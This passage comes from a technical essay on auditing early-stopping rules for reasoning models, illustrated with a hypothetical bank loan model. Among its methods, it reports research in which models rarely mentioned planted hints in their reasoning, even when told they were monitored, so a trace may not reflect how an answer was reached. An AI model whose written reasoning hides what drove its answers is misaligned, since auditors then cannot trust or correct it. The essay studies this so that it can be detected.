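| Record | Entry in this case | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested and actual length | No limit requested, 128 tokens used | Whether the setting describes what the model did |
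| Trigger | Agreement rule | Whether the model, a cap or an outside rule ended the trace |
| Threshold and reading | Two identical answers required, two found | Whether the rule followed its own settings |
| Forced answers with probabilities | 99 and 99, with the probability of each | What the model favoured, and how strongly |
| Trace, closing text, model version and sampling settings | Stored in full | Whether someone else can replay the decision |

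Dong and colleagues kept the forced answers and their probabilities, and anyone can test a rule that uses only such records without rerunning the model. The first row is included because Kraishan found that models often reason for much longer or shorter than the requested length. The trigger and threshold come from the four parts of a stopping rule, and an auditor needs all four to recompute the decision.

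The trace has to be stored because asking the question again produces a different trace. When Dong and colleagues served new requests, their learned rule stopped where the earlier records predicted in only 53% to 58% of cases, although the overall share of early stops was within 5 percentage points of the prediction. Replaying stored tokens avoids this mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues note that a replay reproduces the live decisions if the settings and the verifier's outputs are the same and the rule doesn't alter the trace while monitoring it.

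### Stopping at random points

The random-stop test measures how early stopping changes a model's answers.

1. Store complete traces for a sample of cases.
2. Pick several random positions in each trace and force about eight answers at each.
3. Compare the forced answers with the completed ones, separately for each conclusion.
4. Repeat the comparison at the points where the real rule stops.

The first two steps come from Nguyen and colleagues. They chose random positions because a rule's own stopping points are an unrepresentative sample. A confidence rule, for example, stops only where the model is confident. Their test scored whether answers were correct. Counting changes by conclusion instead follows from the definition of bias used here, and works even on questions with no answer key.

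In a hypothetical audit, a bank's model approves or rejects loan applications. The auditor stops each of 500 reasoning traces at one random point and forces a single answer there. In 450 cases, the forced answer matches the one the model gives after finishing its reasoning. In 40, the forced answer is "reject" and the final one is "approve", and in 10 the reverse happens. Stopping early therefore adds a net 30 rejections. If stopping early favoured neither answer, a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 10 would occur less than once in 10,000 audits. The auditor still needs cases with known outcomes to tell which answers are right.

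The bank can't make this comparison from the answers it has already given because, as Dong and colleagues explain, a loss is defined by an answer that the rule prevented the model from producing. So the bank has to let the model finish on a sample of cases, and keep doing so after deployment.

### Adding a cue that should not matter

The cue test checks whether a bias fades or persists as reasoning continues. It adapts what Urai and colleagues call a conditional bias function. They sorted each person's choices into five groups by response time, then calculated the share of choices in each group that matched the person's bias. Applying this method to reasoning traces is a proposal that follows from the theory.

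1. Write two versions of each case, one with an irrelevant cue that favours a particular answer.
2. Force answers to both versions after 0, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and record the completed answers.
3. At each length, subtract the share choosing the favoured answer without the cue from the share choosing it with the cue.

The auditor has to set the lengths, because the traces that a model lets run long tend to come from harder questions.

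Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, used cues that would suit this test, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B". The cues always pointed to a wrong option, so a model that followed one could not have chosen it by knowing the answer. The test still needs a version without the cue, because a model will sometimes choose the same wrong option without it.

The drift diffusion model predicts very different patterns for the two biases. The table assumes evidence with a drift of 0.1 towards the correct answer, a cue that favours the wrong one, and a choice forced at a deadline.

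| Effect of the cue | Extra wrong answers at T = 4 | Extra wrong answers at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts the start by 1 | 20 points | 3 points |
| Adds a constant push of 0.05 | 4 points | 15 points |

Percentages can mislead when nearly every answer is right, because even a strong push changes few answers. An auditor can correct for this by converting each share to a z-score with the inverse of the Φ in the deadline formula before subtracting. On that scale, the effect of the shifted start falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the effect of the push rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

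A shrinking effect suggests a starting-point bias, and a steady or growing one suggests drift. Neither pattern is proof, because a model that builds on its own early statements could preserve a starting-point bias. If the model's weights are open, an auditor could investigate by deleting the cue from the prompt after the first few hundred tokens and letting the model continue. The effect should stop growing if the cue works by influencing each new step. If the effect keeps growing, the text already written must be responsible.

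### The confidence each answer needs

The threshold test sorts the recorded stops by conclusion and compares how confident the model was at each. Suppose the bank's rule stops at 80% confidence for "approve" and 95% for "reject". If the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the rule allows error rates of up to 20% for approvals and 5% for rejections. The actual rates may be lower, because confidence can jump past a threshold.

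These thresholds also affect how many loans the bank makes. Suppose half the applicants deserve a loan, the model starts at 50%, and its confidence always stops exactly on a threshold. An exact forecast has no predictable drift, so the final probabilities of "approve" must still average 50%. Each approval ends at 80% and each rejection at 5%. If q is the share of approvals,

0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.50

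which gives q = 60%. Out of 100 applicants:

| | Deserve a loan | Do not deserve a loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Rejected | 2 | 38 | 40 |

The bank approves 60 applicants, although only 50 qualify. It approves 24% of those who don't qualify and rejects 4% of those who do. The rule requires evidence of 2.9 in log odds to reject an applicant and 1.4 to approve one, so rejecting takes about twice as much evidence.

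*TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making AI agents' commitments auditable, uses a sequential test like Wald's, with thresholds set by the costs of the two errors. By that standard, the bank's rule makes sense if wrongly rejecting an applicant is the costlier error, but it is backwards if making a bad loan is. An auditor should get the bank to state those costs before looking at the results. *TRACE* also lets a controller defer when further exchange isn't worthwhile. The bank could similarly pass the case to a loan officer.

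An auditor should count stops at a token cap separately. If the model is 60% sure that it should approve when it reaches the cap, the forced answer is "approve" with a 40% chance of error, twice the 20% that the threshold allows. A model that has learned when to halt has no written threshold, but an auditor can force an answer at the point where the model ended its reasoning and compare its confidence when it approves with its confidence when it rejects.

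Using the same confidence threshold for both answers doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. If rejections made with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, then 20% of them are wrong, twice the 10% that the threshold implies. Confidence therefore has to be calibrated for each answer separately.

Even that may not be enough when there are more than two outcomes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) studied networks that can answer at several internal layers. It proved that their confidence can be perfectly calibrated at every exit while their excess log loss is unlimited, because calibrating the top answer leaves the probabilities of the others unconstrained. If the bank can also refer a case, 80% confidence in "approve" doesn't determine how the remaining 20% divides between "reject" and "refer", so the auditor should have all three probabilities.

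### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

The theory shows what a threshold should mean, but a model's stated confidence may not be calibrated. Dong and colleagues avoid relying on it by measuring how often a rule loses a question that full reasoning would have answered correctly, meaning that the model does not answer it correctly when stopped early. In the trace about Allen's age, the question is lost if the model stops at 128 tokens but not at 512.

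The operator sets a limit on the share of all questions the rule may lose, such as 5%, and collects calibration questions with known answers that played no part in designing the rule. The operator then tests thresholds in order, from the most cautious to the most aggressive. If a threshold loses k of n calibration questions, the operator computes the chance that a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would lose k or fewer, and certifies the threshold if that chance is 5% or less. The operator stops testing at the first threshold that fails and deploys the certified threshold that uses the least compute.

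An invented example with 100 calibration questions:

| Confidence needed to stop | Questions lost | Chance of so few losses at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.6% | Certified |
| 95% | 1 | 3.7% | Certified |
| 90% | 3 | 25.8% | Fails |
| 85% | – | – | Not tested |

A threshold of 90% lost only 3% of the questions, but a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would lose 3% or fewer about a quarter of the time. Even a threshold that loses no questions needs at least 59 calibration questions to pass the test, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

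The deployed rule is guaranteed with 95% confidence to lose at most 5% of questions, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. In tests on 15 combinations of model and task, average losses were at most 3.6%.

The guarantee compares early stopping only with full reasoning. If the model wrongly rejects an applicant after a complete trace, stopping early on the same wrong rejection adds no error by that comparison. A certified rule can therefore preserve any drift bias that full reasoning has. Dong and colleagues trained their learned rule on the same basis, counting a stop on a wrong answer as safe whenever full reasoning was wrong too, much as Settle's labels do when an error never changes. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of stopping, but an auditor concerned about bias in the completed answers has to test those separately.

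### When cases change or groups differ

Certification doesn't transfer to new kinds of question. Dong and colleagues took rules certified on one benchmark and used them on another with the same model. Token caps and learned rules each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairings. The worst results were 50.8% for a cap and 45.0% for a learned rule. Most failures occurred when the new task had longer traces. Certifying again on the new task brought average losses below the limit in all 44 pairings. Ordinary changes in a service's traffic are probably smaller than a move between benchmarks, but Dong and colleagues didn't test any method of detecting them.

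An average can also hide a group for which the rule works badly. Suppose 900 of the bank's applicants are salaried and 100 are self-employed. Early stopping loses 2% of the salaried cases and 30% of the self-employed ones. The total loss is 48 cases in 1,000, or 4.8%, so the rule stays within its limit.

*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a related system, which sends each question either to a thinking model or to one that answers directly. On a set of logic puzzles, the system's overall error was 6.04%, within the 8% limit, but the group gap was 10.3 points, with high error on the largest puzzles. Setting a separate threshold for each puzzle size removed the gap but cut the tokens saved from 27.7% to 10.9%, partly because each threshold was calibrated on fewer questions. A guarantee for every individual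 question is impractical because it would require full reasoning almost every time.

The auditor can at least ask for the worst group's result alongside the average. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines worst-group excess risk as the largest amount by which any group's risk exceeds the limit, or zero if none does. The bank's worst-group excess risk is 25 points.

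Separate thresholds also help when the mix of cases changes. If self-employed applicants grow from 10% to 40% of all applicants, the bank's single threshold loses 13.2% of cases overall. If each group stays within 5%, so does any mixture of them. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) proves a similar result for rules that return a set of plausible answers, as long as the cases within each group keep the same distribution. Its groups may depend on the correct answer as well as the question. By analogy, the bank could certify one limit for applicants who deserve a loan and another for those who don't, which would bound the losses in each direction. The bank would need at least 59 labelled cases of each kind.

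### What outsiders can inspect

The rules covered so far differ greatly in how much of the decision an outsider can check.

| How the trace ends | Open to inspection | Hard to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | The limit and every forced answer | Little about the rule itself |
| Threshold on forced answers | Each answer, its probability and the threshold | Why the model is confident |
| Classifier on activations | The score and threshold, given access to the model | What the score responds to |
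| Model trained to stop | Where it stopped and what it would have answered there | What made it stop |
| Halting inside the network | The number of steps and the halting probability, if recorded | The reasoning between steps |

The simplest rule, a certified token cap, saved only slightly less than a learned rule based on forced answers, averaging 20.5% of tokens against 22.7% across the 15 combinations. The learned rule did much better on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, but the cap did better on MMLU-Pro. A classifier on activations, which is harder to inspect, saved less than the rule based on forced answers on both tasks where Dong and colleagues compared them. They tried only a simple classifier on one model, so a better classifier might reverse that result.

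Training the model itself can save far more tokens. AdaptThink-7B, which was trained to skip reasoning on easy questions, used 56.3% fewer tokens than its base model on MATH-500. Only 3.4% of its answers there went from right to wrong, compared with 9.5% on MMLU-Pro. An operator who finds that rate too high has no threshold to tighten and would have to retrain the model or use a different one. An auditor can still compare the two models' answers if the developer keeps the base model available.

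When a model reasons and halts inside the network, an overseer has no written reasoning to read. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built safety classifiers that reason by feeding their internal state back into the network. The classifiers stop when the probability of an end-of-reasoning token passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. The largest takes 1.6 steps on average and decides in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 milliseconds for a similar classifier that writes out its reasons. When someone wants an explanation, a second model writes one from the conversation and the recorded internal states.

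For the largest classifier, another language model judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, but it also accepted 83.8% of those from a version of the explainer that saw only the conversation. A reader could therefore find most of the explanations convincing even if they contained nothing about how the classifier decided. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations need not be causally faithful, and they include an example of a fluent explanation that supports a wrong decision. The number of steps and the stopping probabilities are better audit records. Liu and colleagues also ran the classifier with fixed numbers of steps from one to six, which is close to a random-stop test.

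### Hidden traces, misleading traces and cost

A provider that hides the trace has to run the random-stop test itself or give an auditor the access needed to run it. A summary of the trace is not enough, because the replay requires the exact tokens. Outsiders can still run the cue test at different effort settings, though the results are harder to interpret than those from forced stops.

A more basic objection is that a trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Mehta tested 11 models and found that they mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this only to 21.8%. When told to look for hints, they mentioned one in every trial that had a hint, but also in 68.2% of control trials that had none.

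Some of these figures may be off because Mehta's software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice" as a report, so it could have counted "I notice no hints". If the control trials used the same method, the true rate of false reports could be much lower. The low figure for unprompted mentions is harder to attribute to this method, because loose matching would have raised it. So if a trace never mentions a cue, an auditor can't conclude that the cue had no influence.

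The three tests work even if the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer. They use the model's answers as evidence, either by changing the stopping point or the question, or by comparing recorded confidence with actual errors. If the written reasoning has no effect on the answer, cutting it short won't change the answer, and the random-stop test will show that. None of the tests can show why a trained model wrote its closing marker when it did.

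In Dong and colleagues' experiments, forced answers averaged only 4 to 11 tokens each, and checking at up to 14 points added 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. These figures apply when the software can reuse its earlier computation. If a service charges for the trace again at every check, frequent checks can cost more than early stopping saves.

The random-stop test samples eight ten-token answers at each of five positions. That totals 400 tokens, which is modest for a 3,000-token trace. To estimate finish accuracy, an auditor would sample four new continuations from each position. At an average of 1,500 tokens each, these would total 30,000 tokens, so the auditor would reserve them for a small subset of traces. In work like loan review, the largest expense is probably paying people to establish the correct answers.

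### When early and final answers disagree

An operator that has both an early answer and a completed one must decide what to do when they differ. Asking the same model to choose helps little because it nearly always picks its later answer. Shen and Yao propose a method called DIA, which uses other models instead.

DIA records the model's answer when the model first becomes confident, then lets the model finish reasoning. If the early and final answers match, DIA returns that answer. If they differ, three other models solve the question without seeing either answer or each other's work. If at least two of them agree on a third answer, DIA returns it. Otherwise, DIA returns whichever of the original two answers has more support.

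It matters that the solvers don't see the traces. When Shen and Yao showed other models both complete traces and asked them to choose, the models picked the later answer in over 90% of disagreements, nearly as often as the original model did. Showing them summaries of equal length instead reduced this to between 62% and 70%, but their choices were no more accurate overall.

DIA used the other models for about 17% of questions and beat full reasoning in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task. The average gain was 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 for Qwen3-8B. DIA saves no tokens, because the original model always finishes its reasoning, and its total token use was about 2.6 times that of full reasoning.

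The panel is also a poor replacement for known answers, since it got little more than half of the disagreements right in three of the datasets. Its members may share a default too, and would then confirm it. It would be safer for the bank to have a loan officer read the applications that produce disagreements, since that doesn't require the panel to be right.
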